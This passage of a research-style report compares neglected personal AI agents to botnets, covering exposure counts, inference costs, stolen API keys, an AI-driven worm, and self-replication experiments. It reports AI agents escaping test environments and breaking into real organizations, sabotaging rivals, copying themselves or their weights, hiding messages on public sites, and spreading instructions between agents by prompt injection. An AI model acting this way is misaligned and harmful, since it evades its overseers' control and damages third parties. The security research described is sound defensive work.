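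The researchers matched the reports to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and found 521 instances of 59 types. Access problems, such as exposed panels and overly broad permissions, made up 35%. Another 18% were leaks of sensitive information, and 17% were failures to separate untrusted input from instructions. One user who had connected an agent to Discord and Telegram complained that it sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. An ordinary access mistake matters more in an agent because the agent can act on whatever it can reach.

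The same Reddit discussions contained 543 suggestions for making agents safer. The most common was limiting what the agent can access (27%), followed by isolating it from the rest of the machine (17%) and monitoring what it does (14%). None of the seven groups into which the suggestions were sorted is about installing updates, though some may include suggestions to update.

These reports don't measure how common each problem is. Akhond and colleagues treat them as evidence of concerns, not confirmed flaws, and note that public posts leave out failures nobody noticed. Owners who have forgotten their agent won't post about it on Reddit, so the study probably describes the more attentive owners.

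### Rented servers and hidden home agents

Most of Mirai's hosts were cameras, recorders and routers on home connections. The OpenClaw installations that scanners can see are largely on rented servers. About half of the 63,070 found on 31 March were with three Chinese cloud companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and CyberDesserts places most of the others with cloud companies in Europe and the United States. (SecurityScorecard published its own breakdown by hosting company, but the shares add up to about 156%.)

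This gives hosting companies more influence than they had over Mirai, since they can suspend a server and fix the images that customers install from. A server's address is also worth less to a residential proxy service. But an attacker can gain much more from a server than from a camera. Thousands of the machines in the March data also ran database programs, although it's unknown whether the databases held anything valuable.

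These scans miss most agents behind home routers. They also miss some agents on servers, where tunnels let the owner in without opening a port. The true total is probably higher than the scans suggest, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. Censys' April count is less than 3% of the three million monthly users that Li and colleagues reported that month. Users and installations aren't the same thing, but the gap is large. The hidden agents aren't necessarily safe, since attackers could use either of the browser flaws to reach an agent that accepted only local connections.

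### How the predictions have held up

Unsafe settings spread as OpenClaw became more popular, in much the same way as they had with MongoDB. One kind of installation had an open configuration, and the safe configuration was easy to bypass. The exposure was less severe than MongoDB's because most OpenClaw panels required a token.

The prediction about updates also held in the weeks after the January fix. For the rest of the year, it rests on the comparison with n8n, and the people who run n8n may be more or less careful than those who run OpenClaw.

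Publicity did not reduce exposure at first. Censys' count of exposed deployments almost tripled between the end of January and the end of March, reaching 63,070. In *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, Jeremy Turner of SecurityScorecard says that exposure normally declines after the first scan, but here new users kept adding to it. CyberDesserts reports a 53% fall between February and the end of March and credits it partly to the security warnings, but that figure comes from comparing SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with Censys' 63,070.

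Censys' counts then fell by about 37% between April and July. Some owners may have heeded the warnings, while others may have moved their agents behind a tunnel, or lost interest and switched them off. The counts don't show which of these happened.

It's too early to tell whether some of the 54,000 or more panels still exposed in July will remain exposed long term, but data on other server software suggests they will. Censys tracked four business products for nearly two and a half years, and the share of servers on the oldest versions changed by about one percentage point or less. Most owners of one product, the file-transfer program Cleo, updated after criminals began exploiting it, but before that a median of only 1.9% had upgraded each month.

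Turner also predicted that somebody would try to build a botnet from exposed OpenClaw installations. None of the scanning companies has reported one, and in early February the University of Toronto knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation. Exposure doesn't always lead to attacks, and the Nomad decoy went untouched in 2021. But attackers have already shown interest in OpenClaw. Cruz quotes a team whose decoy received its first probes within minutes, including commands that matched functions in OpenClaw's code.

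## What an agent needs to keep running: inference, bills and stolen keys

Somebody who took over exposed OpenClaw hosts could ignore the agents and use the machines for DDoS attacks, proxies or mining. Using the agents themselves would be harder, because an agent needs a language model for every step. A Mirai bot ran on the infected camera's own cheap chip and cost its operator nothing once installed, whereas the supply of inference limits how many agents can run and for how long.

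### Four sources of inference

Most personal agents use an API key that their owner pays for, and an attacker who controls the host can use it too. The attacker can also give the agent a key stolen from somebody else. Alternatively, the agent can send its prompts to open-weight models that some people run on servers open to anyone. If the host runs an open-weight model itself, the agent needs no outside service for inference.

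| Source of inference | Who pays | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's key | the agent's owner | the owner or the model company |
| A stolen key | the victim of the theft | the victim or the model company |
| Somebody else's open server | the server's owner | the server's owner or their hosting company |
| A model on the host itself | the host's owner | whoever can switch off or disconnect the host |

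Few hosts have enough memory to run their own model. In the compressed form that most hobbyists use, each of a model's parameters (weights) takes half a byte. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 4 gigabytes plus some working space, which a good home computer can spare but a camera or a $5 server would struggle to provide. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheap open-weight model suited to agents, has 552 billion parameters according to DeepSeek (2026), so it would need about 276 gigabytes.

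### What an agent would have to earn

An agent supports itself if

income per day ≥ inference per day + hosting per day

Model companies charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word on average. (These tokens have nothing to do with the login tokens of OpenClaw's control panel.) Output costs more than input, and input that the company has recently processed and kept in a cache costs least. With F million tokens of fresh input, C million of cached input and O million of output a day, at prices p per million, the daily cost of inference is

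p(fresh)·F + p(cached)·C + p(output)·O

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 for fresh input, $0.20 for cached input and $40 for output. Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026) lists that model's off-peak prices as $0.15 for fresh input, $0.003 for cached input and $0.60 for output, all of which double during peak hours.

How much text an agent sends depends on its set-up, so the quantities here are assumptions. The idle agent runs 48 checks a day, each with 10,000 tokens of uncached input and 100 of output. The busy agent calls the model 1,000 times a day, each time with 50,000 tokens of input, 90% of them cached, and 500 of output.

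| Inference per day | Idle agent | Busy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $4.03 | $69.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.07 | $1.19 |

A server at $5 a month adds 17 cents a day. This brings the cheapest case, an idle agent on the DeepSeek model, to about 24 cents a day, nearly 50 times the half a cent that a typical proxy or mining host brought in. The best-paid mining account in the MikroTik campaign made 17 cents per router, which would also fall short, though it would cover the inference if somebody else paid for the server.

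Prices also change quickly. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, the input price of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 15 cents to 3 cents on 24 November 2026 and was back at 15 cents two days later, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026).

An operator who wanted proxy or mining income wouldn't use an agent, since ordinary malware does both without a model. An agent would have to cover its costs by doing something ordinary malware can't, such as paid work or fraud tailored to each victim. The busy agent costs about $41 a month to run on the cheap model, which one small freelance job might cover, and more than $2,000 on Claude Fable 5.2. Covering those costs is therefore hard with the best models and fairly easy with cheap ones, provided the cheap model can do work that somebody will pay for.

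### Stolen keys

A thief who uses somebody else's key doesn't pay for the inference. Security companies call the theft of model access LLMjacking, by analogy with cryptojacking. The fullest account is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), based on cases that Google's incident responders handled. Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that charges in some of these cases exceeded $100,000 in a day, and that some victims had lost $1 million by the time they revoked the access. Cryptojacking usually runs up costs much more slowly.

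The thieves often resell the access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a service that charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and left a single victim with almost $1 million in costs. At $2 a day, such a service would cut the cost of running the busy agent on a top model by 97%. However, Unit 42 warns that resellers may pass prompts to an inferior model and search them for sensitive data.

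A thief who sold access to just one customer at that price would earn about 400 times as much as from a typical proxy host, so the key may be the most valuable thing on an agent's host. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) describes an organized market in which sellers use the same search engines as the MongoDB attackers to find open model services, test them, and sell access through Telegram and Discord. Google expects criminals to favor this business over cryptojacking.

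Personal agents are an obvious place to look for keys. In early February, *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, counted more than 17,500 exposed OpenClaw installations and reported that anyone could download the owners' keys from them. But downloading the keys relied on the January flaw, which by other accounts also required the owner to open a malicious page, so the figure is closer to a count of installations at risk than of installations an attacker could have taken keys from.

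The best-documented theft from an agent's host happened to METR, an organization that tests AI models (METR, 2026). In March 2026 one of its researchers was running agents on a personal server. The server's login check had failed without warning, leaving it open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, got an agent's API key by asking the agent for it, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over the next three weeks.

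METR had security controls and still missed this, partly because its experiments routinely use huge numbers of tokens. The model company had also donated the credits, so there was no bill to notice, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key. An ordinary owner would see a much sharper jump. Techzine describes a three-person startup in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on Google services and was charged $82,314 in two days.

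Even an owner who monitors their account may learn late that a key has been stolen. In cases Unit 42 handled, a reseller was using the stolen key within minutes. But a victim whose family runs a tire shop in Brazil, and whose bill came to $14,000, wrote in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026) that the billing data took ten hours to appear.

Spending caps limit these losses, but many accounts don't have one by default, and owners can mistake an alert for a cap. *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* describes a case in which the developer had set a budget alert. The alert went off as intended, but the charges continued until Google's systems suspended the project. A thief who has taken over an administrator's account can also remove a cap.

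These are mostly severe cases, because people rarely post about losing $15 and incident responders mostly hear about large bills. For a personal agent, a spending cap of $20 a month would make nearly all such losses minor. It would also make a stolen key almost worthless to a reseller. Once the thief had used up the allowance, the agent would stop working, which would be a clear sign to the owner that something was wrong. An owner who had forgotten about the agent wouldn't notice, but would still lose no more than $20 a month.

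### Open model servers

Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models on your own hardware. It accepts only local connections by default, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Anyone who finds an open server can use its models, and the owner pays for the electricity.

The largest survey, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, recorded 175,108 open Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Far fewer would be useful to an agent that needs an answer every half hour. 36% of the hosts appeared only once. About 23,000, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for three-quarters of all observations. Only about 5,000 were both highly capable and highly available, and these were online 87% of the time on average.

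"Capability" in that count refers more to features than to intelligence. Nearly half of all the hosts offered models that support tool calling, which means they can produce commands for other software to run. But the most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and most of the rest of the leading group were smaller. Models this small can sort email or write spam, but they probably can't run an agent for weeks without getting stuck, though SentinelLABS didn't test this.

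Estimates of the total vary as widely as those for exposed OpenClaw panels. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack) reports that a Shodan search in April 2026 found about 25,000 servers. A month later the security company Cyera put the number at roughly 300,000, according to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026). The SentinelLABS total is cumulative and includes many hosts on residential networks, so it probably counts some hosts more than once as their addresses change. Whichever figure is right, a few thousand dependable servers could supply a modest number of agents for free, but not millions.

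Cyera made its estimate while disclosing a flaw that let strangers read an Ollama server's memory, including any API keys in it. An attacker could therefore use keys stolen from an open server to access a much better model than the one it runs.

### A worm that ran on captured graphics processors

Attackers can also install a model on a machine they have broken into. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects a China-linked espionage group has done this inside victims' cloud accounts. Human hackers directed that operation, which would have given them free computing power and kept their prompts away from model companies.

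In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a worm could run on inference from the machines it captures. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, but this one used a language model to examine each machine and work out how to get in. The model was an open-weight one from 2025 that fits on a single data-center graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Captured machines with such a processor would run the model and answer prompts from copies of the worm on weaker machines.

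The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated servers, office computers and small connected devices. On average it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and put working copies of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Only 44% of its break-in attempts succeeded, but other copies kept trying the machines where earlier attempts had failed. Three machines had flaws that became public after the model's training. When given published information about those flaws, the worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts, so it could exploit flaws the model hadn't learned about in training.

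The main runs don't show that the worm could supply its own inference. The researchers had only 30 graphics processors for all their experiments, so they ran every prompt on a shared pool. They tested separately whether the worm could run its own model, using machines with real graphics processors attached, and 22 of 32 attempts produced a working model and a new copy of the worm. They acknowledge that a worm starting from one processor might have spread more slowly.

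The network was also an easy target. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. However, the researchers made no attempt at concealment, whereas a criminal would.

The worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Infections doubled about four times in that period, or once every 30 hours, whereas Mirai's doubled every 75 minutes in its first hours. In the infection model, this worm makes far fewer attempts per day (a low β) but can infect many more kinds of machine (a high V). Patching a single flaw, which would have stopped most earlier worms, would close only one of this worm's routes.

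Five of the 33 machines stood in for computers with graphics processors. Hardly any of the laptops, mini-computers and $5 servers that run personal agents would have a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a worm spreading through them would soon run short of inference. It could use stolen keys to get more. Guan and colleagues kept their worm from using any keys it might find, but they expect that a later one could, and they cite OpenClaw's January flaw as an example of how such keys leak. A worm that relied on stolen keys would again depend on model companies, which could cut off its access.

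### The model company as a point of control

Unlike a botnet, an agent on a rented model needs a continuing service from a company that can read its traffic. The company can see each account's prompts, billing details and usage, and where its requests come from. If the company refuses a key, every agent that relies on that key stops, wherever the hosts are, and no one has to find or clean the hosts first.

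Companies have used this power against deliberate misuse. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google shut down repeated attempts to misuse its Gemini models. This is Google's own account, from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

Model companies have a weaker record on stolen keys. METR itself discovered that its key had been stolen and then told the model company, which had been serving the thief for three weeks. In the $6,000 case, Google's systems intervened only after the money was gone. According to the victims' posts, Google has since promised to block leaked keys, and it gave customers until June 2026 to restrict what their keys can do.

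None of these cases involved a personal agent that its owner had neglected. A model company has little reason to look for neglected agents, because an idle one that keeps checking for work and finding none would bring in about $120 a month on Claude Fable 5.2. The Dutch provider had a similarly weak incentive to quarantine its customers. A company that did look would also make mistakes, because an agent that has waited two months for a rare event sends much the same prompts as one whose owner has lost interest.

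Open-weight models weaken this control, and how much depends on where they run. Any company with enough hardware can offer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so an agent that one company refuses can move to another, though it still needs an account and a way to pay. An agent that uses somebody else's Ollama server needs neither. SentinelLABS points out that such servers have no central monitoring or abuse team, and that nobody may be able to identify the owner. If the model runs on the host's own hardware, the only way to cut off the agent's inference is to switch off the host.

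An agent on a cheap server can't run a strong model locally, even if the model's license allows it. For now, most personal agents therefore depend on a company for inference, and that company can cut them off. This protection will shrink as smaller models improve, and it has never applied to owners with powerful computers at home.

### When the card expires

An abandoned agent usually relies on a server and an inference service that are billed separately, and what happens next depends on which payment fails first. Both payments may continue after the card expires, because banks often pass a renewed card's details to companies that charge it regularly.

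If the hosting payment fails first, the hosting company eventually suspends the server and the agent stops. But the API key remains valid until somebody cancels it, so a thief with a leaked copy can keep using it as long as the model company accepts payment.

If the inference payment fails first, the agent can no longer act, but its server stays online. The timer still fires every half hour, and the model company rejects each request. The server keeps its email logins, files and unpatched software. It is now an ordinary abandoned server, and an attacker can use it for everything earlier botnets used such machines for. An attacker who also wanted the agent could restart it by replacing its key with a stolen one.

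Prepaid credit can postpone this for a long time. At the prices above, $100 of credit would run the idle agent for 25 days on Claude Fable 5.2, but for more than three and a half years on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. An agent that runs a small open-weight model on a home computer doesn't depend on a payment card, so it continues until the computer breaks or somebody unplugs it.

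## Agents with goals of their own: where the comparison breaks

An agent that runs a small model on a home computer could keep working for years after its owner loses interest. People have nearly always run botnets, and police have mostly targeted those people and their control servers. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that agents spreading by copying themselves would have "no single off switch". If that is right, botnets may be a poor precedent for such agents.

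### The argument, premise by premise

The argument runs as follows.

1. An infected device does nothing until its operator sends an order.
2. An agent acts toward goals without waiting for orders.
3. The usual remedy for a botnet is to seize the control servers that send the orders.
4. With a population of agents, there may therefore be nothing to seize.

Infected devices also do some things without orders. A Mirai bot searched for new victims on its own, and Mozi has kept spreading for about two years with apparently nobody in charge. But a botnet without an operator can only repeat what it was programmed to do, because nobody is there to pick attack targets or add new exploits. An agent can try something else when one approach fails.

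An agent's goals are mostly sentences in its text files, combined with tendencies the model acquired in training. *Personality Self-Replicators* (eggsyntax, 2026) calls them "quasi-goals" to avoid the question of whether a language model can really have goals. The argument doesn't depend on the answer, because a timer and an instruction to keep a website online are enough to produce months of unsupervised activity.

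Seizing servers has often failed against ordinary botnets too. Hajime had no control server to seize, and Kimwolf once regrew to two million devices within days of losing its servers. An agent on a rented model is easier to stop in one respect, because the model company can reject its API key. The conclusion therefore applies fully only to agents that run their own copy of a model or can keep finding new accounts.

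Agents that work together don't need a control server either. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers traced OpenAI agents to at least a dozen outside websites, which the agents had used as hidden message boards. Each site's owner could delete the messages, but investigators can't seize every website that lets strangers post.

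### Harm without an attacker

Unlike a webcam, an AI agent can attack someone without being hacked, as Scott Shambaugh found when one published a post attacking him. Some of the harm is minor. In *Rogue AI*, Furze mentions an Australian gym-goer who lost a place on a waitlist to somebody else's AI assistant.

More serious cases have come from AI companies' own tests. After an OpenAI test agent got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had left the test environment and compromised the real systems of three organizations, according to McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*.

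McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, sees these cases as failures of containment and thinks that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Goncalves De Oliviera, in *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, also doubts that the models had "gone rogue", since such incidents arose in hacking exercises. If someone tells a model to break into a practice target and it breaks into a real one, the most likely cause is a badly isolated test, not a goal of the model's own. Still, the three organizations suffered a break-in for which there was no criminal to arrest.

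### Repairing and guarding the host

An agent could make its host safer than any device in the earlier cases, because an agent with access to the host can run OpenClaw's update commands itself. The owner would add the instruction to the agent's checklist once, and the agent would keep following it even if the owner forgot. Daily updates would cut the half-life of vulnerable installations from about a month, the rough estimate for OpenClaw's January fix, to less than a day.

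Nobody seems to have measured how many agents do this. An agent that updates every day would also install a hostile release within a day, and an upgrade could fail with nobody there to notice. An agent that can repair its settings can also weaken them. It might switch off a security check to restore a connection, as some OpenClaw owners did.

Agents may also defend a host against others. *Anthropic Claude Agents Wage Malware 'Turf War'* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in controlled tests by Anthropic, Claude agents sabotaged their rivals and even resorted to self-replicating malware. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* adds that the agents shut down programs and disabled rival accounts.

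In 2016, Mirai was already removing competing malware from the devices it infected. But Mirai's developers had to program that behavior in advance, whereas an agent can invent a defense itself. It might use that defense against a clean-up tool or a technician it mistook for an intruder.

### Fifty kilobytes of text

eggsyntax's post, from March 2026, is about agents that copy themselves without copying a model. Model weights are very large. The biggest set in the tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, took up about 119 gigabytes. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another come to about 50 kilobytes, roughly two million times less. Anyone can download the rest of the software for free, and the copy can rent the same model as the original. eggsyntax calls agents that spread this way personality self-replicators.

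The post illustrates the steps with a harmless example. Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to the hosting company DigitalOcean, then goes to bed. BobClaw uses her login to create a server, installs OpenClaw there, copies over SOUL.md and its other files, and starts the new agent, so two agents with the same instructions are now running. This becomes dangerous when the owner isn't paying attention, or when the copy runs somewhere that no responsible person controls.

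Agents rewrite their own files, so their copies would gradually diverge, and selection may follow. If a change happened to make an agent better at finding hosting or avoiding shutdown, that agent would leave more copies, and the change would become more common. This could happen even if no agent aimed to spread. Agents could also redesign their files deliberately, so they might adapt faster than they would through random changes alone. But many changes would make an agent worse, and eggsyntax accepts that some lines of copies would die out.

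A commenter on the post warned that a half-finished crackdown, like a half-finished course of antibiotics, would remove only the agents that are easy to find and let those that are harder to find take their place. Botnets have already adapted to seizures in a similar way, but their human developers made the changes.

The post considers four routes to shutdown.

| Route | What could defeat it |
|---|---|
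| The hosting company suspends the server | hidden or distributed hosting |
| The model company refuses the requests | a switch to another model, or requests that look ordinary |
| Payment companies cut off the money | cryptocurrency |
| Defenders exploit a flaw in the agent framework | security updates |

An agent that installs its own updates is harder for criminals to take over but also harder for defenders to disable.

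All of these routes require somebody to notice the agent first. From outside, the agent looks like any other small web program that sends requests to a model company. eggsyntax expects harm similar to that of computer viruses, mainly scams, spam and wasted computing power. eggsyntax considers this much less serious than a powerful model copying its own weights, and in the comments put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%, excluding scams started by people.

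### Cost, passivity and control by model companies

Agents that spread this way have to pay for inference, and one critic doubted that they could steal enough money to do so. In March 2026 a capable agent needed an expensive model, and the critic thought cryptocurrency scams could fund few agents.

eggsyntax's answer is that an agent could start on free hosting, use a card the owner had saved, and later earn money from small jobs, donations or fraud. Some experiments with self-funding agents had reportedly succeeded, but most of the evidence was hard to separate from hype. (One of the products on offer was a paid guide to making money with OpenClaw.)

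Another commenter imagined an agent dividing one ether, a unit of cryptocurrency, among 100 copies, and estimated that each copy would get about 5 million tokens of inference. That would last the idle agent in the earlier cost estimate about ten days and the busy one less than two and a half hours. Most copies that did real work would therefore run out of money almost at once unless they found income or stole a key. Cheap open-weight models have since weakened the objection about cost.

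The critic also found agents too passive to spread by themselves. The critic's own OpenClaw research agent had a timer but always asked permission before acting. The critic thought that even a deliberate attempt to build a self-perpetuating agent would fail, because the best models tended not to go along with it. This might change once open-weight models were good enough, since anyone can remove their safety training. The critic expected them to be good enough within six to nine months, between September and December 2026.

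eggsyntax agreed that model companies would have a strong position at first, because only a few offered models good enough for long tasks. But these companies already process tens of trillions of tokens a day, and a successful agent would try to blend in. A company could more easily refuse one known agent than recognize every altered copy of it.

### Moving to another model and persuading people

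A related experiment tested whether a persona, a character that a model plays consistently, could direct its own transfer to another model. The results appeared in *Persona self-replication experiment*, posted in April 2026 on *LessWrong*, a forum where many people discuss AI safety.

The researchers took a prompt from Reddit that described the model as no longer "just a simulation". They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 224 conversations until it readily adopted the persona. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to prompt this model about what a successor should preserve, which produced 50 new conversations. The researchers used these to train a fresh copy of GPT-4o and the open-weight model Llama 3.3.

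Afterwards, the new GPT-4o preferred the persona to six other identities even without the prompt. Its preference score rose from −1.08 to +1.38, compared with +0.88 for the version trained on the researchers' own selection. Llama's score rose only from +0.25 to +0.42.

The original also had to pick out its own answers in 50 comparisons with each copy, when both had the persona's prompt. It chose correctly in 58% of comparisons with the new GPT-4o and 52% with Llama, no better than guessing. But it did even worse against an ordinary GPT-4o given only the prompt, mistaking that model's answers for its own in 39 of 50 comparisons. The test is therefore weak evidence that training made the copies faithful. If anything, it supports eggsyntax's view that a small text file can carry much of what makes an agent distinctive.

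The researchers supplied the accounts, the helper and the plan, so the experiment tested only whether a persona could be moved. It didn't test whether an agent would try to move, or require one to find and pay for a host.

During 2025, some GPT-4o personas spread by persuading users to run prompts that started the same persona in new chats. OpenAI trained its models against them, sent suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removed GPT-4o from its chat service despite protests. This worked because OpenAI controlled the model and was willing to act, and because other developers didn't host the personas. No developer has that control over an open-weight model.

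A personal agent might likewise persuade its owner to keep paying for it. But this works only if the owner reads the agent's messages, so it would least help an agent whose owner has forgotten about it.

### What agents can do in tests

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures separate skills involved in self-replication, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%.

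The models were better at getting money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping access to its host. AISI used simplified tasks and thought that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. These results are also more than a year old. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models have exceeded that trend.

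In tests published in May 2026, Palisade told an agent to carry out all the steps in one run: break into a second machine, find a login, copy a model and its software across, and start the model. A run succeeded if the copied model answered requests. Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models can't reach their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

| Model | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
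|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

In a longer test, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada with a single prompt and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn. Each copy broke into the next machine through a different flaw. The researchers stopped the chain after 2 hours and 41 minutes. Every copy had its own set of the model's weights, so no model company could have cut off its access.

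The targets were easy because they had planted flaws and no defenses, and the researchers gave the agent their addresses. In *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Landymore quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new host would be very conspicuous.

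The smaller Qwen model still needed a data-center graphics processor, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. The Palisade researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding suitable machines for an agent to break into, which they didn't test. An agent that copies only its text files avoids the large transfer and the expensive processor, but it has to rely on somebody else's model.

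### What agents do without orders to copy themselves

An agent that can copy itself isn't necessarily inclined to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) put 21 models in charge of an online service and gave them tasks such as keeping it fast as demand rose. The instructions didn't mention copying, but an agent could solve the problem by starting more copies of itself. The researchers recorded how often each agent made more copies than the task required.

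More than half of the models strongly tended to do this. In the load test, Qwen-2.5-72b made too many copies in all ten trials, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did, although both copied themselves successfully every time. When the instructions forbade using more system resources, OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in 20% of trials, down from 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in every trial, but never more than the task needed.

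An agent that starts five copies when three would be enough may be managing the service badly. Other experiments come closer to showing self-preservation, but in those the researchers supplied the motive. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that 11 of 32 models copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". In a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, which the Palisade paper cites, the researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then took its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the comparison trials.

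AISI reported in December 2025 that it had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. But a person can give an agent this goal by writing it into SOUL.md, and eggsyntax mentions a developer who wants to release self-copying agents. Refusals offer some protection. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of the 82 requests in Palisade's tests, but rewording a request could get past the Qwen models' refusals.

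### Agents redirected by text alone

Someone other than the owner can change the goals in an agent's files. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a worm that spreads between OpenClaw agents through messages, web pages and skills. It gets an agent to change its own startup instructions, and the altered agent then passes the worm on to others. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the host.

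Of 2,250 trials on isolated networks with five models, 63% succeeded. Skills were the most effective route, at 82%. In longer tests the worm passed through as many as five agents in a row, but it tended to weaken because models reworded the text. An adapted version also worked on a separate agent framework, Hermes Agent.

OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the worm completely, but none of the public configurations that the researchers examined had the necessary protections switched on. The worm may spread less easily outside the laboratory, since many personal agents rarely exchange messages with other agents.

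An agent that strangers can redirect this easily doesn't have very firm goals of its own. One version of the worm included instructions for agents to fetch further orders from a web address. The attacker could use that address much like a control server, and the police could seize it. Agents that resist new instructions, including instructions to stop, are the most likely to escape that remedy.

### Forecasts of runaway agents

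In 2024 METR described "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct threat. Palisade's tests have since shown that models can copy themselves onto easy targets. Meanwhile, AI companies have given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. According to the Palisade paper, Anthropic stopped using it to trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up releases.

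In a later scenario, *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, the first runaway agents appear in mid-2026, after the release of a capable open model, and about 100,000 are operating by November. Most are trying to earn money, often for the people who released them.

AI agents don't seem to have escaped in large numbers. In October 2026, Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that agents had already broken into outside systems and out of test environments, but that full escape remained hypothetical. A few quiet agents could have gone unnoticed, but 100,000 of them trying to earn money would probably have attracted attention.

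Anthropic expects the obstacles to shrink soon. It warned in October that small models may be months away from copying themselves onto small devices, and that such a program "would be challenging to shut down" (ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026). The devices could include smart TVs and ovens (Nolan, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, 2026). If Anthropic is right, agents could eventually run on some of the kinds of device that Kimwolf used. However, Anthropic competes with the makers of free models, so it is not a neutral judge, and limited memory remains a constraint on such devices.

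### What an agent changes in the infection model

In the model used for Mirai, the number of infected machines settles at V − (γ/β)N, where V is the number of vulnerable machines, γ is the cleaning rate, β is the rate of infection attempts and N is the total number of machines. An agent could change V, γ and β, but not N.

An agent that installs fixes on its host reduces the number of vulnerable machines (V). Guan and colleagues' worm, by contrast, had many vulnerable machines to target but spread slowly (high V, low β). An agent that guards its host against clean-up lowers the removal rate (γ), while a model company that refuses the agent's API key raises it.

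The table applies some of these changes to the earlier example, with N = 100,000 and β = 2. The sizes of the changes are assumptions.

| | V | γ | Infected at steady state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 0.5 | 75,000 |
| Agents guard their hosts, halving the cleaning rate | 100,000 | 0.25 | 87,500 |
| Half of the hosts repair themselves | 50,000 | 0.5 | 25,000 |
| Both | 50,000 | 0.25 | 37,500 |
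| The model company stops agents after half a day on average | 100,000 | 2 | 0 |

In this example, self-repair does more good than guarding does harm. But the agents that repair their hosts may also be the ones that resist removal, which a single cleaning rate for all machines does not account for.

The equation is a worse fit for an agent that rents its servers, because such an agent doesn't need vulnerable machines. Its growth depends on whether it can save enough for a copy before somebody shuts it down. The busy agent on the cheap model costs about $1.36 a day to run. If it earned $1.50 a day, it would take about ten weeks to save the $10 for a copy's first server and inference. If hosting and model companies usually stopped such agents within a month, the population would shrink even though each agent covered its costs.

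### One abandoned mini-PC, three ways

If someone sets up a mini-PC at home, leaves its remote login open to the internet with a weak password, and forgets about it, what happens next depends on what the machine is running.

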